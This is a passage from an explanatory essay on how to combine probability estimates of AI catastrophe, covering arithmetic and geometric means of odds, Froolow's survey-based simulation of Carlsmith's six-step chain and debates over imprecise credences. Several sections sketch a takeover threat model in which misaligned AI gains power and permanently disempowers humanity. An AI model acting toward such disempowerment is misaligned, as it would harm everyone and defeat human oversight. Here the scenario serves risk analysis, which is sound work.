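The risk from repeated events also depends on more than the mean. Suppose two successive generations of AI system each carry the full risk in the table. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 19.5%. Using 14.0% for each generation and treating the two as independent would give 26.1%, which is too high because the same model is right both times. If that is the pessimistic model, the first generation has usually already caused the disaster, so the second adds little.

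Some actions affect which model is true. Rheingans-Yoo imagined drawing a ball from one of two urns, with a 10% chance overall that the ball is dangerous. That 10% can be made up in many ways, and the table shows how much two interventions would reduce the risk in three of his examples. One makes it five percentage points more likely that the draw comes from the safer urn. The other halves the odds of a dangerous ball in whichever urn comes up.

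| How the 10% arises | Reduction from favouring the safer urn | Reduction from halving the odds in both urns |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of an urn with 9.9% risk or 10.1% risk | 0.01 points | 4.7 points |
| Even chance of an urn with 19% risk or 1% risk | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| 10% chance of an urn with 99.1% risk, otherwise 0.1% | 5.0 points | 0.1 points |

A person who knows only that the risk is 10% can't tell which intervention to fund. Choosing an AI training method that is less likely to produce dangerous goals is like favouring the safer urn, while monitoring whatever system results is like halving the odds.

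Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to giving a single P(doom) because part of the uncertainty about AI is what people will choose to do. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the practice "defeatist" and prefers several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. One person may give a high figure because the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because it could but won't. If readers mistake the second view for the first, a preventable disaster may start to look inevitable. A defender of averaging can accept all of this, because the law of total probability applies separately to each possible response, and choosing between responses means comparing the results.

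### Who reasons this way

Few researchers have published a list of models with weights. More often, researchers give a middling figure and explain it by saying that they can't rule out either extreme, or that informed people disagree with them.

Geoffrey Hinton's familiar estimate of 10% to 20% is of the latter kind. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes him telling an audience in 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. The page omits his explanation that he doesn't usually say so because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10% to 20% takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows. When an interviewer asked him for a number the year before, he laughed and put it between "naught percent and 100 percent", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

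Hinton did not describe a calculation, but a rough one illustrates how far he was deferring. If his own estimate was 50% and his colleagues' average matched the 16.2% mean in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, he would have had to give his own view a weight of at most 11% to end up at 20% or below.

This sort of modesty distorts the average of the published figures. If nine researchers privately think the risk is 5% and a tenth thinks it is 50%, their mean is 9.5%. If the tenth announces 15% out of respect for the others, the mean of the announced figures is 6%, because the views of the nine count once directly and again through the tenth's adjustment. It helps if people work out their own estimate before they look at anyone else's. Katja Grace, who led the survey, explained how she thinks about the question in a 2023 talk, *Will AI end everything*, and listeners told her it helped them feel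 able to think about it themselves instead of deferring.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, is a less clear case. In his essay *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, he reports that other people's estimates range from about 1% to 99%, and he attributes this spread to how little anyone knows about when powerful AI will arrive and how. His own answers are near the middle. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reports that Karnofsky puts roughly even odds on things going well even if humanity stays reckless. Karnofsky has also written that aligning AI systems of roughly human ability might be trivial or fiendishly hard. Giving real weight to both possibilities produces a middling estimate, but he has not published his weights.

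Paul Christiano explained his estimates similarly in 2023, writing that he had equally little sympathy for people who were confident that takeover would be a real and difficult problem and people who were confident that it wouldn't. Because his answers changed from day to day, a reader suggested that he treat them as samples of one underlying belief and report their mean. Scott Alexander describes the same wavering in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* and gives about 33% if forced to choose.

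Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah was asked how likely the company considered each of three scenarios, in which making AI safe is easy, moderately hard or close to impossible. He declined to give an official answer but thought that the staff averaged out to something near "a uniform prior over possibilities", because so little evidence favoured any of them. This describes the average of a divided group, some very pessimistic and others optimistic, not the view of a typical employee. Converting it into a probability of catastrophe also requires a risk estimate for each scenario. Equal weights on the three models in the table above would give a mean of 33.4%, but different risk estimates would give a different figure.

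The fullest published example comes from Titotal, a sceptic, who invented a character named Harriet. She gives a 5% weight to a model in which doom is almost certain, 70% to one in which it has a 1% chance, and 25% to one in which the chance is about one in a trillion. Her mean estimate is 5.7%, and 88% of that comes from the model she thinks least likely. Titotal accepts that such a mixture makes sense but is still suspicious of anyone who reports only the 5.7%.

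### Where the weights come from

Nobody measured Harriet's 5%, or the 10% in the three-model example. According to 凤凰网, Jensen Huang objected to Hinton's figure on the grounds that a number doesn't become scientific just because a scientist says it. His objection applies at least as well to a weight on a model of AI takeover. Researchers can use the law of total probability to calculate a mean from the weights, but not to find the weights themselves.

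Giving every possibility equal weight doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as one possibility. With three scenarios, the pessimistic one gets a third of the weight. If the easy scenario is split into two versions, the pessimistic one gets only a quarter, although nothing about AI has changed. One forum commenter gave an extreme example, in which every possible number of people alive after advanced AI arrives is equally likely, from zero up to the population of an intergalactic civilisation. Extinction is then one outcome among an astronomical number, so its probability is practically zero.

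Titotal argued the point with a story about a modest cosmologist. A journalist asks him for the probability that our universe is a simulation whose operators will shut it down. The cosmologist says he has no idea. When pressed for a number, he spreads his belief evenly over the orders of magnitude from one in 10¹⁰⁰ up to certainty, giving 1% to each. His median is one in 10⁵⁰. The journalist calculates the mean and prints a headline saying the cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown. The cosmologist then receives a device that would permanently remove the threat but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. Going by the mean, he should switch it on, which Titotal thinks would be mad.

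Nearly all of the 1 in 230 comes from the top two orders of magnitude, and their weight depends on where the scale begins. If the cosmologist had started at one in 10¹⁰, the same method would have given 1 in 23, and starting at one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would have given 1 in 2,300. A reader of the story replied that a distribution so sensitive to an arbitrary floor can't represent total ignorance, and that the cosmologist had no good reason to assign a 1% probability to the risk being 10% or more. That seems right. The averaging was correct, and the mistake was to treat a convenient distribution as what the cosmologist believed. But the reader also concedes a good deal to titotal, since someone with only a clever argument to go on may find it very hard to say what they believe.

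Defenders of averaging answer that people who refuse to choose weights use some anyway. Suppose a government accepts the risks in the three-model table, keeps the middle and optimistic models in the same proportion, and acts as though the overall risk were 6%. It is then giving the pessimistic model less than a 0.5% chance of being right. If officials stated that figure openly, others could ask them to justify it. Critics of Anthropic challenged Olah's near-uniform prior in a similar way, complaining that a company which finds every scenario possible can always point to whichever one favours its current plans. Publishing weights would at least make that harder.

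Researchers can also recalculate the mean under several sets of weights to see whether a decision changes. If the weight on the pessimistic model is anywhere from 5% to 20%, the mean lies between 9.8% and 22.5%. Someone who would pay for a precaution at any risk above 5% doesn't need a more precise weight.

The derivation also assumed that one of the listed models is right. As with the collider, the researcher needs a fallback estimate in case they are all wrong. If she reserves 20% of her credence for that case, the mean could be anywhere from 11.2% to 31.2%, depending on the fallback.

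### What the number leaves out

The mean can be a reasonable estimate even though, as critics also complain, it matches no model anyone holds. Pessimists think the risk is 90%, optimists think it is 0.1%, and both would reject the researcher's 14.0%. No single roll of a die gives the average of 3.5, but a gambler is still right to use 3.5 when pricing a bet on the total of many rolls. The researcher is saying how strongly to expect a catastrophe while she doesn't know which mechanism is at work, not that some mechanism produces one 14% of the time.

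Designing a policy for a world in which the risk really is 14% would be a mistake, though, because she is sure she doesn't live in one. Suppose safety testing would halve the risk under the middle model and do nothing under the pessimistic one, while an international halt would do the reverse. Testing would then lower the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points, and the halt would lower it by 4.5. To compare the two policies, she has to work out what each would do under each model and then average the results, without using the 14.0% total.

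Readers also can't tell from "14%" alone whether it rests on knowledge or ignorance. A surgeon might say 14% because 14% of patients died in thousands of similar operations, while the researcher says it because she can't choose between three stories. The two should accept the same bets on a single case, but one striking test result could move her estimate to 35.6% and would barely change the surgeon's. The surgeon's credence is more resilient, meaning that new evidence would shift it less.

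The natural reply is to report resilience as well. Karnofsky tried this in 2016 when forecasting the arrival of transformative AI rather than catastrophe. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". A comment under Joseph Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that lower bounds like these leave readers unsure what the writer expects and anchor them to the lowest number given. Publishing a mean with its models and weights avoids that problem. A reader who thinks the pessimistic model deserves a weight of 2% instead of 10% can recalculate the mean and get 7.3%.

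## The case for a median, a geometric mean or the whole distribution

The researcher in the three-model example reports a 14.0% risk, although she is 90% sure that the right model implies 10% or less. Critics of averaging find this misleading, because most of the number comes from a small chance of a very dangerous world. They would rather report a figure closer to where most of the probability lies, such as the median or a geometric mean, or publish the whole distribution.

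### Froolow's simulation

The health economist Froolow (2022) gives the fullest version of this argument applied to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the essay that prompted Rheingans-Yoo's two-coin example. Froolow entered it in a contest in which the Future Fund, part of the FTX Foundation, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% once someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. It said that a figure as low as 3% would make it rethink its strategy.

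Froolow borrowed a chain of six steps from Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. All six have to happen for AI to escape control and cause a catastrophe. He asked readers of three online forums how likely each step was, given that AGI exists and the earlier steps have happened. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 called themselves experts, some only marginally.

| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
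|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| AGI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
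| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **All six steps multiplied** | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| **Direct answer about the whole chain** | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Most analysts would have stopped at 18.7%, but Froolow also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each run, the program randomly picked one respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplied them. He took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humanity has seen no sign of aliens.

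After 5,000 runs, 33.2% of the simulated worlds had a risk below 1%, about half had a risk below 3%, and 7.6% had a risk above 35%. The arithmetic mean was 9.65%. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of odds, which very low estimates pull down strongly.

### Why a chain of steps looks safe

Multiplying probabilities produces a lopsided distribution because a high probability at one step can't make up for a low one at another. If four steps are each 60% likely, a fifth is 10% likely and a sixth is certain, the product is 1.3%.

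The effect is easy to calculate for a simpler chain of six independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 100%. If three of the steps are at 20%, the overall risk is 0.8%, which is also the median. The risk is below 1% in about two thirds of cases. The average for each step is 60%, so the mean overall risk is the product of six 60% probabilities, or 4.7%. It is higher than the median because a few very dangerous cases raise it.

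Uncertainty about independent steps therefore skews the distribution without lowering its mean. Froolow's simulated mean of 9.65% is still about half of the 18.7% he started from, because his averages for the individual steps were also geometric means of odds, which exceed arithmetic means when most answers are high. Had he multiplied the arithmetic means, he would have got about 9.65% without a simulation.

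Froolow cared more about the shape of the distribution than about the 1.6% figure. He compared relying on a mean to stocking a clothes shop with trousers for the average person, who has 1.97 legs. He argued that funders should prepare one strategy for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk world, and spend much more on finding out which one they are in. It might be worth giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI in a high-risk world, while governments in a low-risk world could treat AI roughly as they treat natural pandemics. The most informative question in his data was whether people could contain an AGI that had already gained some power.

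The trouser comparison works for choosing a strategy but not for placing a bet. Although nobody has 1.97 legs, someone who gives each simulated world equal credence should bet on a catastrophe as if its probability were 9.65%. Froolow was averaging probabilities, so his mean is already the chance of a catastrophe. The paper on aliens is different in this respect too, because it averages numbers of civilisations. A high average number is compatible with a good chance that there are none.

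### Objections to the simulated worlds

A commenter on the essay imagined two forecasters, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives every step a 10% chance, for an overall risk of one in a million, and Bjorn gives every step a 99% chance, for an overall risk of 94%. If one of them is right and nobody knows which, the risk is 47%. But Froolow's program would mix their answers, pairing Aida's view of one step with Bjorn's view of the next. Most of the simulated worlds would then match neither person's beliefs, and the mean would fall to 2.6%.

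Froolow replied that answers to different steps were only weakly correlated in his survey, and he recalculated the results with each respondent's answers kept together. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, a change he thought tolerable when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. But the arithmetic mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's 15%. The comparison is rough because some respondents had skipped questions, but a reader who prefers the arithmetic mean would no longer have a reason to think the fund's estimate too high.

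The other main objection is that Froolow varied the parameters and kept the model's structure fixed. Nate Soares had complained that Carlsmith's chain makes catastrophe look unlikely by requiring six things to go wrong. One could just as well assume that catastrophe is the default and list what must go right. If survival depended on the six steps in the simpler chain above, the median risk would be 99.2% instead of 0.8%. Whether most simulated worlds look safe therefore depends on which outcome the modeler breaks into steps.

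Froolow acknowledged this limitation and asked someone with more expertise in AI to work on it. He tried merging some steps to leave four, which removed the most extreme low risks but hardly changed the geometric mean. In a later essay he modelled whether AI catastrophe or a solution to alignment would come first, with the timing of both uncertain. This structural change alone cut the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7%.

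### The formulas

Someone with estimates p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ that add up to 1 can combine them in several ways. One is the arithmetic mean of probabilities, the weighted sum w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ. For the geometric mean of odds, each estimate pᵢ first becomes odds oᵢ. The combined odds are

O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ,

and the combined probability is O/(1 + O). Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so people also call this method averaging log odds. Extremizing adds one more operation, which is to raise O to a power d greater than 1. This pushes the result away from 50%, towards 0% or 100%.

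In the three-model example the odds are 9, 1/9 and 1/999, with weights of 10%, 50% and 40%. The combined odds are 9^0.1 × (1/9)^0.5 × (1/999)^0.4, or about 0.026, which gives a probability of 2.6%. The median is 10%, because 40% of the weight lies below that estimate and 10% lies above it.

| Summary | Optimistic model implies 0.1% | Optimistic model implies one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 14.0% | 14.0% |
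| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% | 0.17% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with d = 1.5 | 0.42% | 0.007% |

Unlike the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean depends mostly on exactly how low the optimistic model's risk estimate is. If any model with some weight gives a risk of zero, the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other estimates. The median is not sensitive to either extreme, but it can jump. If the weight on the optimistic model rose from 40% to just over 50%, the median would drop from 10% to 0.1%.

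### New evidence and exclusive outcomes

In 2021, the researcher Jaime Sevilla recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default way to combine experts' probabilities, partly because it is externally Bayesian. This means that if the experts agree on how strongly a new piece of evidence supports a claim, combining their probabilities and then updating on the evidence gives the same result as having each expert update first and then combining.

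The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether experts' estimates are combined before or after they are updated on new evidence, provided the experts agree on how strong that evidence is. Suppose two experts put a risk at 1% and 50%, and both consider a test result nine times as likely if the danger is real. The geometric mean of odds rises from 9.1% to 47.5% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, combining first gives 25.5%, which the test raises to 75.5%. If the experts update first, their estimates become 8.3% and 90%, with a mean of 49.2%. The statistician Christian Genest proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, weighted geometric pooling is the only method for which the order doesn't matter.

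The mathematician Alex Mennen disagreed that it is desirable. The test result is also evidence about the experts, since the one who thought it more likely deserves more trust afterwards. If a positive result has a 90% chance when the danger is real and a 10% chance otherwise, the first expert expected one with probability 10.8% and the second with probability 50%. Shifting the weights in that proportion and then averaging the updated estimates gives 75.5%, the same as combining the estimates before updating. So the arithmetic mean handles new evidence consistently as long as the weights change too.

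Mennen's own case for the arithmetic mean, in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, begins with the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes must add up. If exactly one of three outcomes will happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each, then by symmetry each outcome should get a third. The arithmetic mean gives that result. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.4%. The median does worse, giving each outcome 25%, for a total of 75%.

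Rescaling the three figures to add up to 100% would fix this case. Mennen objects that the probability of A would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg make the related point that a rescaled geometric pool is defined only for a particular list of outcomes.

That matters for AI because researchers choose how to divide up the bad outcomes. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction at 9% and of permanent disempowerment at 1%, while another reverses those figures. Both put the total risk at 10%, and pooling those totals gives 10%. But pooling extinction, disempowerment and survival as three separate outcomes gives a total risk of 6.25%, even though neither expert put it below 10%.

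### Very low estimates

Sevilla's other theoretical argument concerns an expert with inside information. If an outsider puts a risk at 10% and an insider puts it at one in 1,000, the arithmetic mean is about 5%. It is still about 5% if the insider says one in 10,000 instead, so the insider's extra confidence has almost no effect. With the same change, the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

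Whether the low estimate should have that much influence depends on where it came from, which a reader can't tell from the numbers alone. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* described ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket will win. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so anyone who takes the arithmetic mean will think tickets are a bargain. Another commenter applied the same numbers to the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people calculate that such a long sequence is very unlikely to turn up, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

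Toby Ord, who co-wrote both *Probing the Improbable* and the paper on aliens, worried that using the geometric mean would lead to bad decisions. One option is certain to be worth 10. Another is worth 500 if it succeeds and nothing otherwise, and two experts put its chance of success at 10% and 0.1%. The risky option is the better choice under the arithmetic mean, which gives it an expected value of 25.25, but not under the geometric mean, which gives about 5. If the second expert says 0.0000001% instead, the geometric mean puts the risky option's expected value below 10 even when the prize is a thousand times larger. Ord thought that was crazy when one of the two experts still sees a 10% chance.

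He also gave an example in which the arithmetic mean does badly. Two experts put the chance that an institution will fail in any given year at 10% and 0.1%, which imply expected lifetimes of 10 and 1,000 years. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected lifetime is 505 years. The arithmetic mean of the two annual risks implies 19.8 years, and the geometric mean implies about 100. The reliable method is to calculate the quantity that matters under each estimate and then average the results.

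### When experts know different things

Sometimes the right answer lies outside the range of the estimates. In another of Ord's examples, a dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players each look at their own card and say that the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Any average of their estimates is also 50%, but the third player is certain to win. Neither of the first two would have said 50% while holding the king, so the third player must have it.

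In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each of several formulas gives exactly the right probability. The arithmetic mean is right when the estimates describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. The geometric mean of odds is right when two experts are repeating the same evidence, or when both have exaggerated independent evidence by doubling their log odds. If two well-calibrated experts start from 50% and see independent evidence, their odds should be multiplied without taking a root, so two estimates of 80% combine to 94%.

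Pettigrew and Weisberg show that geometric pooling can leave too much uncertainty when the evidence is independent. Suppose one person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses of a coin, and another sees 30 heads in a different 100. Pooling their beliefs about the coin's bias geometrically gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. The pooled belief is centered correctly, but it is less certain than it should be, because together the two have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses.

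Extremizing is meant to restore some of that lost strength. With two experts, squaring the geometric mean of their odds is the same as multiplying their odds together. But extremizing pushes estimates away from 50%, which makes sense only if the experts started at 50%. Suppose two people each estimate a 10% risk of AI catastrophe from independent evidence. If both started at 50%, their evidence lowered their estimates, and the combined risk is 1.2%. But if both started at 1%, the evidence raised their estimates, and the combined risk is 55%. Since there is no agreed starting point for AI catastrophe, it isn't clear in which direction to extremize.

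### Tests on questions with known answers

Researchers can use forecasting data to compare these rules without settling the theory. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. Sevilla reports that the extremized geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score, and that the geometric mean of odds without extremizing beat both the median and the arithmetic mean.

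A forecaster who posts as Simon M then tested the rules on 847 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. Besides the Brier score, he used the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is again better. He calculated each score with and without extra weight on recent forecasts.

| Summary | Brier, recent forecasts weighted more | Log, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights |
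|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The arithmetic mean performed worst every time, but the differences were small. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the Brier score about twice as much as switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean.

Mennen suspected that the geometric mean did well only because it gives more extreme probabilities and the forecasters had been too cautious. Sevilla tested this by extremizing each average with the power that gave it the best score, this time on 899 Metaculus questions. The gap in log score shrank from 0.022 to 0.005, so Mennen was mostly right. Sevilla had chosen the powers after seeing the outcomes, and Simon M warned against expecting them to keep working. Metaculus forecasters had been markedly underconfident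 before 2020 and much less so afterwards.

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that weighted sums of probabilities can do very well when data determine the weights. They combined forecasts by pairs of AI language models on resolved questions. In 11 of 16 groups, some pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model. Each group shared more than 1,000 subquestions. The researchers learned the weights from separate training questions, which nobody could do for theories of AI takeover.

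There are further reasons to doubt that these results carry over to rare catastrophes. About 36% of the Metaculus questions resolved yes, so the scores mostly reflect how each rule handles ordinary probabilities. Sevilla found that the two averages usually differ by no more than 3 percentage points when the estimates all lie between 10% and 90%. In the three-model example, they differ by more than 11 points because one estimate is 0.1%.

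Very low estimates may also be more informative on Metaculus than in debates about AI. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated forecasters who each look at a developing event at a random time. Those who look later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities, so a rule that favours extreme forecasts does better. Someone who forecasts 0.1% the day before a deadline has often seen news that others missed, but people who put AI risk at 0.1% have usually seen much the same evidence as everyone else and draw a different conclusion from it.

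### Choosing the average to fit the estimates

Sevilla later narrowed his recommendation. He now advises the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions exclude one another, and the geometric mean of odds for experts who have each taken everything into account. He compares the first group to hedgehogs, who reason from one big idea, and the second to foxes, who draw on many. Mennen also considers the arithmetic mean right when one model is roughly correct and nobody knows which.

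Under this rule, the researcher with three models should report 14.0%, because she believes exactly one of them is right. The 2.6% would be a reasonable summary only if the same three figures came from experts who had all weighed the pessimistic and optimistic arguments and still disagreed. Even then, the case for it rests on forecasting results from much less extreme questions.

Published estimates of AI risk are not all of the same kind. Geoffrey Hinton's private figure of more than 50% is closer to the output of one model, while his public figure of 10% to 20% takes other people's views into account. A survey that asks only for a probability will collect some answers of each kind, and no single formula suits the mixture.

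Rheingans-Yoo proposed using both averages at different stages:

1. Combine the experts' estimates of each input with the geometric mean of odds.
2. Put a distribution around each combined input and work out the resulting distribution of overall risk.
3. Take the arithmetic mean of that distribution.
4. Act on the mean.

If three experts put an input at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the first stage gives about 1%. Someone who still thinks all three values are equally plausible should bet using their mean, 3.7%. The result depends on how much of the experts' disagreement remains after the first stage. With Froolow's survey, the result is 18.7% with no spread around the combined inputs and 9.65% with the full spread of the original answers.

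Froolow objected to the last stage because acting on a mean discards the distribution. But as Rheingans-Yoo's urn example shows, a distribution helps with choosing an action only if it separates what the action can change from what it can't. Froolow's distribution separates survey answers, so a funder deciding whether to support work on containing AGI would still have to judge whether that work could lower the probability from one respondent's 90% to another's 10%, or whether one of those respondents is wrong.

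## The case for giving a range and no single number

The mean, the median and the geometric mean all need weights, and the researcher with three models may have no grounds for choosing between the weights that gave her a mean of 9.8% and those that gave her 22.5%. Some philosophers think she should then give only the range. In their view the range is her credence, and she would be claiming more than she knows if she gave any single figure inside it.

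### Credences without exact values

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga describes a stranger in the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Elga asks how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. There are no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to appeal to, so 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%. An interval, such as 10% to 80%, can therefore seem like a better answer.

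Elga rejects that answer, but he quotes several philosophers who accept it. Isaac Levi held that an exact judgment can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the evidence available. Peter Walley thought that beliefs based on little evidence should be indeterminate to reflect the lack of information. James Joyce would represent a person's beliefs by all the probability functions that the evidence doesn't exclude. Each function gives every claim an exact probability, consistent with the others. In these philosophers' view, even someone with unlimited computing power would be wrong to name an exact figure on the same evidence.

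Philosophers say a person has an imprecise credence when a set of probability functions, rather than a single one, represents their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. If every member puts the risk of AI catastrophe above 5%, the person believes that it is above 5%. If the members disagree about whether it is above 14%, the person has no view on that.

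Averaging the probability distributions in a set would add information that the evidence doesn't contain. Suppose we know only that ice takes between one and four hours to fall through a cloud four kilometres deep. Spreading belief evenly over the hours gives a two-thirds chance that it takes more than two hours. But the ice must also fall at between one and four kilometres an hour, and spreading belief evenly over the speeds gives a one-third chance that it falls slower than two kilometres an hour, which is the same event. A forecaster who keeps both distributions in the set doesn't have to favour either. The philosopher Jake Chandler used this kind of case to argue against exact credences. It also applies to AI, where a forecaster could spread belief evenly over the years until some milestone or over the speed of progress towards it.

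The Stanford Encyclopedia gives another example, which is less convincing when applied to a single person's beliefs. Two experts both think that accidents at two AI laboratories would be independent, but one gives each accident a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their views gives each accident a probability of 1/2 and both together 5/18, which is more than the 1/4 that independence would give. The average therefore treats an accident at one laboratory as evidence that the other will have one, which misrepresents the experts, since both reject that link. But a person who thinks that one of the experts is right and doesn't know which should reason this way, because an accident at the first laboratory suggests that the more pessimistic expert is right.

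Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, list imprecise probabilities among the tools for risks that analysts can quantify only roughly. They add that for general-purpose AI systems, the uncertainty often can't be meaningfully quantified at all, even as a range. They are writing about everyday harms, such as malfunctions and misuse, not extinction.

### The unknown coin and Ellsberg's urn

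One person has watched a coin land a hundred times, with heads on about half the tosses. Another is about to see the first toss of a coin that may be biased in either direction by any amount. If each had to give a single number, both would put heads at 50%. With imprecise credences, which can be ranges, the first person would still say 50%, but the second would say 0% to 100%. In Joyce's terms, the balance of evidence is even in both cases, but its weight is much greater in the first.

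People seem to treat the two kinds of 50% differently. The best-known evidence is a thought experiment by the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each of four bets on its color pays the same prize.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
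| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, each time choosing the bet whose chance they know. No exact probabilities fit both choices. Preferring I to II implies thinking red more likely than blue. Preferring IV to III implies thinking blue or yellow more likely than red or yellow, and therefore blue more likely than red. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately and have no wish to change.

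Later experiments have often found the same pattern, though some suggest it is rarer than Ellsberg's readers assume. It may also have a simpler explanation, which is that people suspect a trick. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it, and the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think people carry this suspicion over to the urn. The choices Ellsberg described are therefore good evidence that people distinguish known from unknown chances, but weaker evidence that they should.

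### Elga's two bets

Elga argues against imprecise credences on the grounds that nobody can sensibly say how a person who has one should act. Let H be any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Elga describes two bets on H in advance, then offers them one right after the other.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

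A person with an exact credence p expects to gain 15 − 25p dollars from Bet A and 25p − 10 dollars from Bet B. Bet A is worth taking if p is below 60%, and Bet B if p is above 40%. Anyone with an exact credence who cares only about money will therefore take at least one of them.

For a person whose credence is 10% to 80%, Bet A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50 and Bet B anything from −$7.50 to $10, so it seems she may refuse each. But if she refuses both, she gets nothing, even though she knew from the start that taking both would earn her $5 for certain.

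Elga notes that someone could design such a pair of bets against any imprecise credence. The wider the range, the larger the sure gain a person could miss. If the difference between winning and losing each bet were $100, a person with a range of 10% to 20% could miss nearly $10, and a person with a range of 10% to 80% could miss nearly $70.

She could avoid the trap by always betting on the midpoint of her range, which is 45%. But then she would have to value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is hardly justified if her evidence is too thin for an exact credence. Refusing Bet A might instead narrow her credence to between 60% and 80%, so that she will accept Bet B. Elga objects that, by the same logic, putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. She could also follow a rule against refusing both bets in a row. But Bet B offers her the same $15 gain and $10 loss whether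 or not she was offered Bet A first, so if she cares only about money, it is hard to see why the earlier refusal should matter.

Defenders have answered in several ways. Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets, because he thought separate choices need not fit the same probability function. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also defend rules that allow the refusal. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, instead points to a rule for imprecise credences that forbids refusing both. Elga has acknowledged this in a published correction, but Bradley and Steele think the rule gives odd results in other cases. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if an imprecise credence is a kind of vagueness, like the blurred line between bald and not bald.

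The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the same argument would also show that all goods must be comparable, which few would accept. People often can't rank two very different goods, and this causes similar trouble when they make one choice after another. This seems a fair defense of imprecise beliefs, but people who use a wide range to judge each choice separately can still miss gains they would have seen by looking at the choices together.

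### Evidence that widens a range, or doesn't move it

New evidence can widen an imprecise credence, which philosophers call dilation, although learning more usually makes people surer. In Roger White's example, someone knows nothing about a claim X. White writes "X" on one side of a fair coin and "not X" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He paints over the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin. Before she looks, her credence in heads is exactly 50%. Then she sees "X" facing up. The coin has landed heads if and only if X is true, so her credence in heads must now equal her credence in X, which is anywhere from 0% to 100%. Seeing "not X" would have left her with the same range.

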